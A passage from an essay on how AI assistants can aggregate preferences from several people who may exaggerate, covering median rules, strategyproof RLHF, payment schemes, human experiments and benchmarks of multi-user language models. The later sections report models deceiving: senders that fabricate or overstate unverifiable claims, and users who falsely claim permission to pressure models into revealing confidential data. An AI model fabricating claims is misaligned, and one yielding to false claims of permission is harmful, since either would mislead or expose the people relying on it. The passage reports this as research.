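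Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without informative proposals. Workers in the top fifth by ability got 19 percent fewer jobs and those in the bottom fifth got 14 percent more. Total welfare fell by only 1 percent, partly because employers saved on wages.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent. The effect appeared within a month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion.

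Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. Like a demonstration in a collegial arrangement, such a score requires work, because it summarizes the jobs a worker has done. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favor established workers over newcomers, who have no record.

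## Assistants that fix their rule before hearing the reports

Costly signals keep people honest by making lying burdensome. An assistant can also remove the benefit of lying by deciding in advance how it will respond to reports. In the cheap-talk games, the assistant heard the reports first and then chose what seemed best for the group, which gave people a reason to distort their reports. A committed assistant publishes a rule before anyone reports and applies it afterwards, even if by then it would prefer a different setting.

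### What a promise is worth

In the heating example, where the flatmate wants 0.05 more than the assistant would choose, the assistant does better by letting the flatmate set the thermostat than by relying on free reports. It does better still if it promises to grant any request up to 0.95. A flatmate with θ = 0.4 then asks for 0.45 and gets it. Flatmates with θ above 0.9 all get 0.95, which is what the assistant would choose for that group. The promise cuts the assistant's average loss from 0.0159 under free reports to 0.0023, and the flatmate's from 0.018 to 0.0003.

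This works only if the assistant keeps its promise. When it hears a request for 0.45, it can infer that θ is 0.4 and would rather choose 0.4. A flatmate who expects it to switch to 0.4 asks for more, and the two are again playing Crawford and Sobel's game.

Committing to a well-chosen rule cannot hurt an assistant, because it can always promise the responses it would give in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. But committing to a bad rule doesn't help. For example, if the assistant promises to average the reports, people exaggerate as much as the scale allows, as they do with the naive assistant that Renault and Trannoy analyzed.

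### Why nobody can manipulate the median

The median of an odd number of reports is the middle one when we put them in order. Suppose an assistant promises to set the thermostat to the median, you report your ideal temperature, and the median is above it. Reporting any other number below the median wouldn't change the setting, and reporting one above it would either change nothing or move the setting further from your ideal. The same argument applies in reverse if the median is below your ideal. If the median equals your ideal, you already have what you want. Honesty is therefore a best reply whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof.

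The argument requires only that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal point and likes settings less the further they are from it on either side. The loss does not have to grow with the square of the distance, and someone can mind being too cold more than being too hot.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people report only their ideal point. He showed that such a rule is a kind of median if it is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks an outcome when another would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The assistant may add fixed votes of its own, one fewer than the number of people, and take the median of all the votes. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these extra votes phantom voters. The proof that nobody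 gains by lying still holds with phantoms, because to each person a phantom is just another report they can't change.

When two flatmates know each other's ideals and a naive assistant averages their reports, the outcome is the median of their two ideals and 0.5. An assistant could get the same setting from honest reports by adding a phantom vote at 0.5 and taking the median. For three people, phantom votes at 1/3 and 2/3 reproduce the result of naive averaging.

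### Three people and one thermostat

To see how much is lost by getting honest reports, suppose three people have independent ideals, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The cheap-talk figures below follow from the shares of variance that people's reports reveal when an assistant averages them.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per person | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant knows every ideal | 0.0556 | 100% |
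| Finest cheap-talk equilibrium | 0.0606 | 82% |
| Median with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.0617 | 78% |
| Yes-or-no cheap talk | 0.0625 | 75% |
| Plain median | 0.0667 | 60% |
| No reports | 0.0833 | 0% |

The plain median does worse than cheap talk even though everyone tells the truth. If the three people want 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the assistant learns this exactly but chooses 0.2, although the mean, 0.4, would minimize the summed squared loss. The median has to ignore how far the third person is from the others, because any rule that responded to that distance would give this person a reason to exaggerate it. In cheap talk, the assistant learns less but uses all of it.

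The gap widens in larger groups. For an odd number of people n, the plain median achieves 3/(n + 2) of the possible gain, which is 23 percent for eleven people and 3 percent for a hundred and one. In a large group, the median is hardly closer to the mean than 0.5 is, and an assistant that knows tastes are uniform could choose 0.5 without using the reports.

Phantoms recover much of the loss. Suppose the setting lands on a phantom at *a*, with one person above it and two below. The person above wants (1 + *a*)/2 on average, and each person below wants *a*/2. The phantom should sit at the mean of the three, which is (1 + 3*a*)/6, so *a* should be 1/3. By symmetry, the other phantom belongs at 2/3. For people who want 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this rule gives 0.333, which is much closer to their mean of 0.4 than their median of 0.2 is. In large groups, the best phantoms raise the share of the gain to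 about 75 percent, the same share as with yes-or-no reports.

The assistant needs to know how tastes are distributed to place the phantoms well, but not to use the plain median. Suppose three people want 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66, and the assistant wrongly believes that tastes are uniform. If it asks each of them whether they want more than 0.5, all three say yes and it chooses 0.75, which gives a summed loss of 0.0475. Choosing the median, 0.62, gives a summed loss of 0.002.

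Under the median, people also don't have to agree on an equilibrium, because each person can report their ideal without thinking about the others. In the finest cheap-talk equilibrium, everyone has to know where the cuts are, and a group that fails to coordinate may end up babbling.

### Can an AI assistant keep to a rule?

The assistant in an assistance game is badly suited to keeping this kind of promise, because it does whatever is best given its current beliefs. After hearing honest reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, it would choose the best setting, 0.4, instead of the median, 0.2. People who foresee this will exaggerate. The assistant can therefore get exact reports only if its designers prevent it from choosing whatever setting it believes is best after hearing them.

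One solution is to have the assistant only collect the reports, while a separate program that anyone can read computes the median. Another is to have the assistant minimize the sum of the distances between the setting and people's ideals, instead of the sum of the squared distances. The median is then its best choice after honest reports, so it has no reason to break its promise, and full honesty is an equilibrium even without commitment. However, this objective gives less weight to people whose ideals are far from everyone else's.

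Committing to a rule is in some ways easier with software than with a human decision-maker, because a company can publish the assistant's code, freeze it, and let users try out different reports. Later changes are harder to rule out, so for the commitment to be credible, users need to trust the operator as well as the code. The operator could update the assistant between the reports and the decision, or keep the reports and use them for something else. Someone who truthfully reports 0.9 to an assistant that takes the median this month might regret it if next month's version takes a weighted average and uses the stored report.

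A simple rule is also much easier to inspect than a trained neural network. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews rules that computers learn from data, especially for auctions. A common training method searches for the lie that would benefit a participant most and penalizes the rule for that benefit. The search can miss the best lie, so a rule may appear strategyproof in training but fail when someone searches harder. Methods for proving that a trained rule is strategyproof exist only for restricted settings, whereas the proof for the median takes a few lines.

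### When preferences have no single peak

When an assistant uses the median, people with some kinds of preferences can gain by lying. Suppose three colleagues let an assistant set a meeting at the median of the times they request. Two of them ask for noon and 5 p.m. The third prefers 9 a.m., finds 5 p.m. almost as good, and hates noon. If this colleague honestly asks for 9 a.m., the meeting is at noon. If they ask for 5 p.m. instead, the meeting is at 5 p.m., which they prefer to noon.

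Gibbard's 1973 result for rules that choose from people's rankings is called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Under this theorem, if people may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, a strategyproof rule that uses no chance has to let one person decide. An assistant that wants honest reports from everyone must therefore know something about the shape of people's preferences, limit itself to two outcomes, use chance or make people pay. As we saw, adding chance allows little more than drawing a person or a pair of outcomes at random.

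### One strategic labeler

The theorem matters for how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of responses, and the company trains a model to give the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and three colleagues assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length or friendliness. The training method estimates each labeler's weights from their choices and looks for the policy with the highest average reward.

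Suppose response A has 0.5 units each of detail and friendliness, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no friendliness. One labeler values only detail and the other only friendliness. The first labeler can get B by pretending to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler's true reward | 0.50 | 0 |
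| Sum if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First labeler's claimed reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sum after the false claim | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The paper shows that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. Because the method favors whoever seems worst off, labelers have a reason to appear worse off than they are.

A single lie can also destroy almost all of the group's welfare. For example, eleven labelers might compare response A, which is accurate, with response B, which is long and useless but briefly mentions a certain product. Ten labelers care only about accuracy, and A is worth about 0.1 to each of them. The eleventh cares only about the product and values B at 0.01. If the eleventh falsely claims to love long responses, with a weight equal to everyone else's weights combined, the estimated total for B can slightly exceed that for A. The method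 then chooses B, and the group's true welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. With other numbers, the loss can be arbitrarily close to total.

This example depends on the ten honest labelers caring only mildly, while the eleventh can claim a weight ten times as large as any of theirs. If the ten cared as strongly as the eleventh claims to, A would win by about ten to one and the lie would fail. Limiting how strongly anyone can claim to feel would reduce the damage, but it would also prevent people with strong preferences from reporting their full strength.

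### The price of a guarantee

Strategyproof methods avoid this kind of manipulation, but they can also do very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has.

The proof treats each possible response as a candidate in an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Suppose there are five labelers and the method always picks the first labeler's favorite response. That response is worth 1 to the first labeler and nothing to the rest. The first labeler's second choice is worth 0.99 to them and 1 to each of the other four. The method therefore produces a total value of 1, about 20 percent of the 4.99 that the second choice would have produced.

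Choosing a labeler at random does not help in the worst case. Suppose each of the five labelers has a different favorite, worth 1 to that labeler and nothing to the others, but all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Whichever labeler is drawn, the total value is 1, while the shared second choice would give 4.95. A method that picks two candidate responses in advance could find this compromise only by luck, and the chance is negligible when there are enough possible responses.

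These are worst cases, and they depend on labelers having preferences of almost any form. To get a better guarantee, the researchers restrict the problem so that something like the thermostat's median can work. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. For each labeler separately, find the feature weights that make that labeler's choices most likely.
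2. Around each estimate, draw a region that probably contains the weights the labeler is using.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Do this for every combination of weights in the regions.
4. Judge each policy by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the policy that does best by this test.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, since it avoids policies that look good only because the data say little about them.

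The crucial assumption is that the model can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then includes as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median matters. If three labelers give length weights of −0.2, 0.1 and 5, the median is 0.1 and the model writes long responses. The result would be the same if the first labeler reported −100 or the third reported 0.1. With an odd number of labelers, the method in effect holds a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature.

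The independence assumption is strong. Real responses cannot be both as brief and as thorough as possible, and the two responses in the earlier example also violate the assumption, because neither combines B's detail with A's friendliness. When more of one feature means less of another, a labeler can get more of one by exaggerating their dislike of the other.

### How good the approximate guarantees are

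If labelers could state their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. In practice, it has to estimate the weights from noisy choices, and an honest labeler's estimate may come out with the wrong sign. A labeler might then gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when the comparisons say little about some policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

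Such methods can usually guarantee good performance only with data that are informative about the best policy. Because a lie could steer the model toward any policy, the comparisons must be informative about all of them to limit the gain from lying.

The researchers also bound how far the method's welfare falls short of the best possible. One part of the bound is proportional to √(d/k), so it shrinks as the number of labelers, k, grows. The other part is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, which raises the total number of comparisons eightfold.

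The first part of the bound relies on the claim that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their average, which holds when tastes are symmetric but not in general. Suppose 60 percent of labelers slightly dislike long responses, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 percent strongly like them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so long responses are better for the group. The median is −0.1 however many labelers there are, so the method keeps responses short. As with the thermostat, the rule is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people feel, and it makes the wrong choice when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

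### Choosing from a menu

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that people can report their preferences exactly and ask which rules are strategyproof. Their answer builds on a 1990 result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof if and only if it in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on the others' reports and gives that person their favorite item from it.

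Suppose two flatmates report thermostat settings of 0.4 and 0.7, and a third wants 0.6. Under the median rule, the third flatmate's menu contains every setting from 0.4 to 0.7, and an honest report gets them 0.6. If the assistant averages the reports, their menu runs from 0.367 to 0.7. It still contains 0.6, but an honest report gets them 0.567, and they have to claim 0.7 to get 0.6. Averaging fails because an honest report may not get people the setting they want, even when it is on their menu.

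The menu test can confirm that a rule is strategyproof, but it doesn't produce a list of the rules that are. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof rules, even for simple lotteries over a few options, so they study particular families of rules.

In this model, the assistant answers many queries, each with two possible answers, and people's payoffs add up across queries. Suppose everyone votes on every query, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely, as in majority voting. Honest voting is then always best, because a vote affects only its own query and cannot hurt the answer it supports. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, since each vote is between two answers.

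Random dictatorship also belongs to this family. For each query, the assistant draws one person at random and gives the answer that person would choose. The designer sets each person's chance of being drawn before any reports arrive. As long as reports cannot affect these chances, people can see that honesty is best without knowing what the chances are. The assistant doesn't have to hold a lottery or store a separate model for each person, because a single model with fixed parameters can provably give each person the same expected payoff as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as we like.

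### Direction without intensity

Ordinary RLHF resembles random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the mix of queries is the same in use as in training, people's expected payoffs are the same as if the model answered each query by copying a randomly drawn labeler's choice. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, and each labels the same share of every kind of query, this is a random dictatorship and honesty is their best strategy.

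But in the usual model, people sometimes pick the answer they like less, especially when their preference is slight. A labeler who slightly prefers A might choose it 60 percent of the time. By choosing A every time, they would look like someone with a strong preference and pull the result further toward A. The researchers prove that a labeler always gains by exaggerating a little more, so no best report exists. If everyone keeps exaggerating, their choices show only which answer they prefer. A respondent in a large group who marks "strongly agree" instead of "agree" has the same effect.

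Yes-or-no reports about a shared thermostat also show only direction, but they are honest only as long as people don't know too much about each other's reports, whereas a vote on a separate query is honest whatever the others do. Suppose three flatmates say whether they want a setting above 0.5, and the assistant counts each "yes" as 0.75 and each "no" as 0.25, then takes the average. A flatmate who wants 0.6 and thinks the others are equally likely to say either does best to say "yes". If they learned that both others had said "yes", they would rather say "no", because the setting would then be 0.583 instead of 0.75.

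The reason is that the thermostat has many possible settings, and the flatmates' answers together determine which one they get. An assistant could make its rule strategyproof by committing to just two settings, such as 0.25 and 0.75, and picking the one the majority prefers. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, but the assistant could no longer choose 0.5 for a divided group.

### What honest rules lose in practice

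A rule that counts only which answer each person prefers can badly neglect people who feel strongly. Suppose one person would gain 20 from answer A and nine people would each gain 1 from answer B. The group gains 11 more in total from A than from B. A random dictatorship chooses A only one time in ten, so on average it does worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no random dictatorship can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare.

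They also measured the loss on four sets of real choices. Participants decided which patient should get a kidney, which group should receive donated food, whom to save in trolley problems on the Moral Machine website, and which of two language-model responses was better. The researchers estimated each person's preferences and compared an equal-weight random dictatorship with the policy that maximizes the sum of payoffs, measuring both relative to a coin toss. In the table below, the majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, and accuracy is how often the estimated preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

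| Choices | Majority margin | Accuracy | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.66 | 88% | 15.7% |
| Model responses | 0.60 | 75% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 80% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 60% | 41.8% |

The losses are moderate, and they are smaller where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how much they cared, so a random person's choice was often good for the group. The Moral Machine figure is the least certain because the estimates there predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance, and noisy estimates can make people seem to disagree more than they do.

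These comparisons assume that people report honestly under the best possible policy. In practice, people would have a reason to exaggerate if a company used their answers to maximize summed welfare, and how much of the policy's advantage would remain cannot be estimated from the data. The strategyproof rule could therefore lose less welfare than the table suggests, and it might even produce more welfare than the other policy.

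Random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than the alternatives when people's choices were nearly deterministic, but it still left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The researchers show how to maximize welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen minimum. Such a policy gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which may tempt others to exaggerate how badly off they would be.

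### Charging for influence

If people can pay, an assistant can maximize summed welfare and still get honest reports. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others. Suppose two flatmates want 0.4 and 0.7, and one unit of loss is worth one unit of money. Without the first flatmate, the assistant would choose 0.7. An honest report from the first moves the setting to 0.55. The second flatmate then loses 0.0225, so the first pays that amount and also loses 0.0225 from the setting. If the first claims 0.1 instead, they get the 0.4 they want but pay 0.09, which is twice the 0.045 they lose in total by reporting honestly.

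*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) extends such payments to a provider that trains one language model for several clients with different preferences. If the provider maximizes the clients' total welfare without using payments, clients can usually do better by misreporting their preferences. The right payments make honest reporting each client's best choice, and it remains approximately the best choice when the provider measures preferences with some error.

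This may suit companies that already pay for a shared model. It is less suitable for flatmates or a public survey, because the same payment means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and whoever receives the money must not gain a reason to influence the reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

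## What people and language models do

Strategyproof rules sacrifice some welfare to prevent exaggeration, so it matters how much people exaggerate when nothing stops them. In most laboratory experiments, people reveal more and trust each other's messages more than equilibrium theory predicts. Researchers have also tested language models as listeners and as speakers. But nobody seems to have published the most direct experiment, in which several people with different tastes report to one AI assistant that acts on a compromise. The available evidence comes from related settings, some much closer to a shared assistant than others.

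### One speaker and one listener

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was an early test of Crawford and Sobel's game. The experimenters varied how far the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged. As theory predicts, senders disclosed more when preferences were close. As preferences moved apart, the receiver's action less often matched the state, the fact that only the sender knew.

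In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) ran a similar game with five possible states and compared behavior with the most informative equilibrium. Senders' messages revealed more about the state than that equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs for both sides were still very close to the equilibrium prediction.

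In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found the same overcommunication among subjects in Taiwan. The subjects' behavior was closer to equilibrium when there were three states instead of five.

Blume, Lai and Lim surveyed 25 years of cheap talk experiments in 2020. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, draw two conclusions from this survey. The prediction that people convey less information as their interests diverge is well supported, but there is little or no support for the prediction that messages will sort states into intervals. People tend to name a specific number somewhat higher than the true one, rather than saying something like "low" or "high" as the theory predicts.

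All of these experiments have one speaker with a known bias, so they are only analogous to a shared assistant. Most also let people send only a number, whereas people usually talk to an assistant in ordinary language.

### Two managers and a principal

*Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a shared assistant. The experiment implements Alonso and colleagues' model of a company, with a principal in the role of headquarters. Each manager privately learns a number between −1 and 1 that describes what their division needs, then sends the principal any number on the same scale. The principal then makes both divisions' decisions and earns the average of the managers' payoffs.

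This is the same game as two thermostats in rooms that leak heat into each other. The gap between the decisions counted a third as much as each division's own need when coordination mattered little, and three times as much when it mattered a lot. The predicted share of variance revealed is 94 percent in the first case and 88 percent in the second, close to the 86 percent for two people who share a single thermostat.

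The experimenters recruited 238 students at a university in Mexico City, and 134 of them played the version with a principal. Everyone played 15 paid rounds with new partners and randomly assigned roles. After each exchange, subjects guessed the needs they had not seen and earned more for accurate guesses. The table combines results from Evdokimov and Garfagnini's paper and its supplement.

| | Weak need to coordinate | Strong need to coordinate |
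|---|---|---|
| Variance revealed, predicted | 94% | 88% |
| Variance revealed, all rounds | 82% | 60% |
| Variance revealed, last five rounds | 88% | 76% |
| Variance revealed, without reversed signs | 97% | 90% |
| Untrue messages | 28% | 42% |
| Average distance of message from truth | 0.04 | 0.09 |

People revealed somewhat less than predicted, but the estimates are imprecise and neither shortfall is statistically significant. Much of the shortfall comes from cases where a message or guess had the opposite sign from the number it was supposed to track. Some were probably typing errors, since people had to type a minus sign for negative numbers. Excluding all these cases raises both estimates slightly above the prediction, but that may go too far, because someone could also reverse a sign on purpose.

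Most of the untrue messages were only mildly untrue. If a principal believed every message and then followed the theory, managers would do best to misstate their needs by 0.10 on average in the first case and 0.21 in the second. They misstated them by about two fifths of those amounts. A listener who took every message literally would also have done better than the subjects did, with implied shares of 90 and 75 percent.

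The bigger departure from theory was in how principals used the information. When deciding for one division, they should have put a weight of 0.71 on that division's need and 0.29 on the other's when coordination mattered little, and 0.54 and 0.46 when it mattered a lot. They used 0.95 and 0.05 in the first case, and 0.66 and 0.34 in the second, so they gave each manager too much of what that manager asked for. Poor communication accounted for only about 20 percent of the excess losses under a principal when coordination mattered little, and 7 percent when it mattered a lot.

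This generosity also changed the managers' incentives. Given the principals' actual weights, a manager would want the principal to think the division's need was closer to zero than it really was, by 18 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Under the theoretical weights, the manager would want the principal to think it was 25 or 75 percent further from zero. Managers who faced these principals had no good reason to exaggerate, so their honesty is weaker evidence about human nature than it first appears. An assistant with a single setting cannot be this generous, because moving the setting toward one person moves it away from someone else.

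Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute the principals' choices to uncertainty. In two further treatments with 60 students, everyone saw both needs, and the average weights no longer differed significantly from the theory's predictions. Ordinary risk aversion explains at most 17 percent of the principals' failure to coordinate. They find it more plausible that principals dislike ambiguous messages or want to reward managers for sharing information, neither of which need be true of a programmed assistant.

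The experiment also has only two people reporting at a time, so it cannot show whether larger groups exaggerate more. The best evidence on that is the public-goods experiment in *Group size and common value public goods*, in which larger groups exaggerated more.

### Experts who know the same facts

A listener can check the reports of people who know the same facts against each other, but can't check reports of private tastes this way. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's method, which combines the answers of two biased experts so that neither gains by lying. They recruited 249 students at New York University. Both experts saw a pair of points, one on each of two circles, and each recommended a pair to a listener, who then chose. In theory, the listener can find the exact points in every treatment.

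The treatments differed only in the direction of the experts' biases, given here in degrees. Accuracy is 0 percent if the listener learns nothing and 100 percent if the listener always picks the right points.

| Biases on the first circle | Biases on the second circle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and +60 | +60 and 0 | 77% |
| −30 and +50 | +50 and +30 | 57% |
| −45 and +45 | +45 and +45 | 40% |

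In the first treatment, each expert is unbiased about one circle, so the listener only has to follow the unbiased expert on each. Listeners picked the exact point on both circles, out of 129,600 possible pairs, in nearly a quarter of their choices. In the other two treatments combined, they did so once in 665 choices.

In the last treatment, both experts give overstated recommendations on the second circle, and those recommendations don't reveal by how much. The listener can estimate the overstatement from the first circle, where the experts exaggerate in opposite directions. The further apart their recommendations are there, the more they are exaggerating, so the listener should subtract half of that gap from their average recommendation on the second circle. The gap averaged about 123 degrees, so listeners using this method would have subtracted about 62 degrees on average, fairly close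 to the actual overstatement of about 53. Instead, they subtracted about 29 degrees however far apart the experts were.

Vespa and Wilson attribute at least half of the lost accuracy to listeners' mistakes of this kind. The experts mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own biases, roughly as the theory assumes. Software could easily make the correction that people missed if the experts' biases were known.

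*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2014) reports a similar pattern in a simpler game with two issues and two possible values for each. Subjects behaved as theory predicts when each expert shared the listener's interest on one issue, but less so when the experimenters removed that overlap in some states.

### Honesty or limited reasoning?

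The two main explanations for overcommunication are that people dislike lying and that they think only a step or two ahead. In the heating example, where the bias is 0.05, a flatmate who thinks one step ahead expects the assistant to believe the report, and so adds 0.05. An assistant that is a step ahead of this flatmate subtracts 0.05, and a flatmate who expects that adds 0.10. Equilibrium requires this reasoning to continue without end. If everyone stops after the same few steps, flatmates with different preferences still make different claims, except near the top of the scale, and an assistant that knows where people stop can work out their true preferences.

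We can't tell which explanation is right from a single exaggerated report, because in Kartik's model of lying costs, someone who minds misreporting by some amount as much as the setting being wrong by the same amount also exaggerates by about 0.05. Observing people over many rounds could help distinguish the two, since strategic reasoning should improve with experience, while there is no obvious reason for a dislike of lying to fade.

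Results are mixed on whether people's messages become more truthful with experience. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment with two competing senders, exaggeration grew over time. Each sender's preferences were private, as in a shared household, so receivers could not correct for a known bias. In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment, messages were on average closer to the truth in the last five rounds than over the whole experiment. Of their 238 subjects, 75 never sent a false message. Some may have valued honesty for its own sake, but others may have noticed that the principals were already generous.

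Other findings fit limited reasoning better than a dislike of lying. People came closer to equilibrium in a game with three states than in one with five, though lying is presumably just as unpleasant in both. A dislike of lying also cannot explain why listeners undercorrect, since listeners have nothing to lie about. Limited reasoning and a dislike of lying probably both affect behavior, with the dislike strongest in a minority who are nearly always honest.

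This matters for a shared assistant because people who reason only one step ahead are easier to understand than people in equilibrium. Take n people with independent, uniformly distributed ideals who reply as well as possible to an assistant that believes them, and so multiply their distance from 0.5 by n where the scale leaves room. Anyone within 1/(2n) of the middle then reveals their exact ideal, and everyone else reports 0 or 1. An assistant that understands this achieves a share of the possible welfare gain equal to

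1 − (n − 1)³/(4n³).

If the assistant takes the same reports at face value and averages them, the share is only

1 − (n − 1)²/n².

| People | Finest equilibrium | One-step exaggeration, understood | One-step exaggeration, believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 97% | 75% |
| 3 | 82% | 93% | 56% |
| 10 | 77% | 82% | 19% |

A naive assistant does only moderately worse than in equilibrium with two people, but loses most of the benefit of asking with ten. The results in the middle column could easily change, because people who notice that the assistant discounts their reports may start to reason a step further.

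### Language models that serve several users

If naive averaging works so badly, it matters whether a language model would recognize exaggeration. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of models with several users, and it evaluated 26 models. In one task, users with different levels of authority make conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to accept and carry out the requests that fit the hierarchy and the company's goals, and refuse the others.

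The selection score below is 100 if the model accepts exactly the right requests, and it falls when the model accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one. Execution measures how accurately the model carried out the instructions. In a separate task, the model had to schedule a meeting that suited everyone.

| Model | Selection | Execution | Meetings scheduled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8% |
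| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0% |

The best models resolved nearly all the conflicts, but newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on selection, well above GPT-5.4. Conflict also made models less accurate at carrying out users' requests. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 percent when requests were compatible to 86.8 percent when they conflicted, and Claude-Haiku-4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent.

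These scores measure how well a model follows stated priorities, not how well it resists exaggeration. The designers fixed who outranks whom, so a model could succeed without judging how much anyone cared about a request. Yang and colleagues explicitly leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work. The meeting task, which was the hardest, comes closer to testing resistance to exaggeration because the model has to ask people about their schedules. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85 to 75 percent when participants initially disclosed only part of their availability. But a simulated participant who holds back some free hours is not necessarily trying to influence the result, and each person's stated availability is scored as correct.

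Some users in a third task did lie. They falsely claimed permission to see confidential data, or played a role to pressure the model. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 but was much less helpful to people who did have permission. Here too, the model could have checked claims of permission against a list of authorized users, but an assistant has no such list for checking how warm people really like their rooms.

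Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, enforced permissions and authority in ordinary software around the model instead of in the model itself. On the same tests, their system kept private data safe in all the access-control attacks and raised instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 percentage points. This setup resembles a shared assistant that collects reports while a separate program computes the median. It suggests that designers can make a model keep to a fixed rule, though they still have to choose a rule that people cannot manipulate.

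### Language models that judge claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested models on claims that are hard to check. One model played a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller, and described a profile of 12 or 24 attributes to another model. The sender gained if the receiver overrated certain attributes, while the receiver gained from an accurate estimate. The receiver could give up some of its gain to verify some claims, but half of the attributes could not be verified.

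Five models played both sender and receiver, and they differed greatly as senders. GPT-4.1-mini almost never exaggerated, while Grok-4.1-Fast overstated unverifiable attributes more than any other model in the larger version of the game. Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging. As receivers, the models departed from the sender's claims on about half of the attributes, weighted by importance. They also rejected some true claims, and GPT-5-mini did so most often, on 22 percent of the attributes by weight.

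The researchers then turned the game into cheap talk by making claims free and removing all verification, with Grok-4.1-Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. The sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. The receiver became more suspicious, and its estimates were less accurate than in either the original game or a version where it could see the truth of every disclosed attribute.

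Being suspicious in general therefore did not help the receiver as much as knowing how far to correct a claim. The same may be true of shared assistants, but the result comes from one pair of models and a single sender who describes facts rather than preferences. A receiver who knows that a seller wants to look good can at least guess the direction of the exaggeration, but when people's tastes differ, some exaggerate upward and others downward.

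### Language models that speak for people

People may also have a model send messages for them. The *Truthful AI Advisors* benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 messages. Each model received θ, its bias b and the payoff rule before sending a message.

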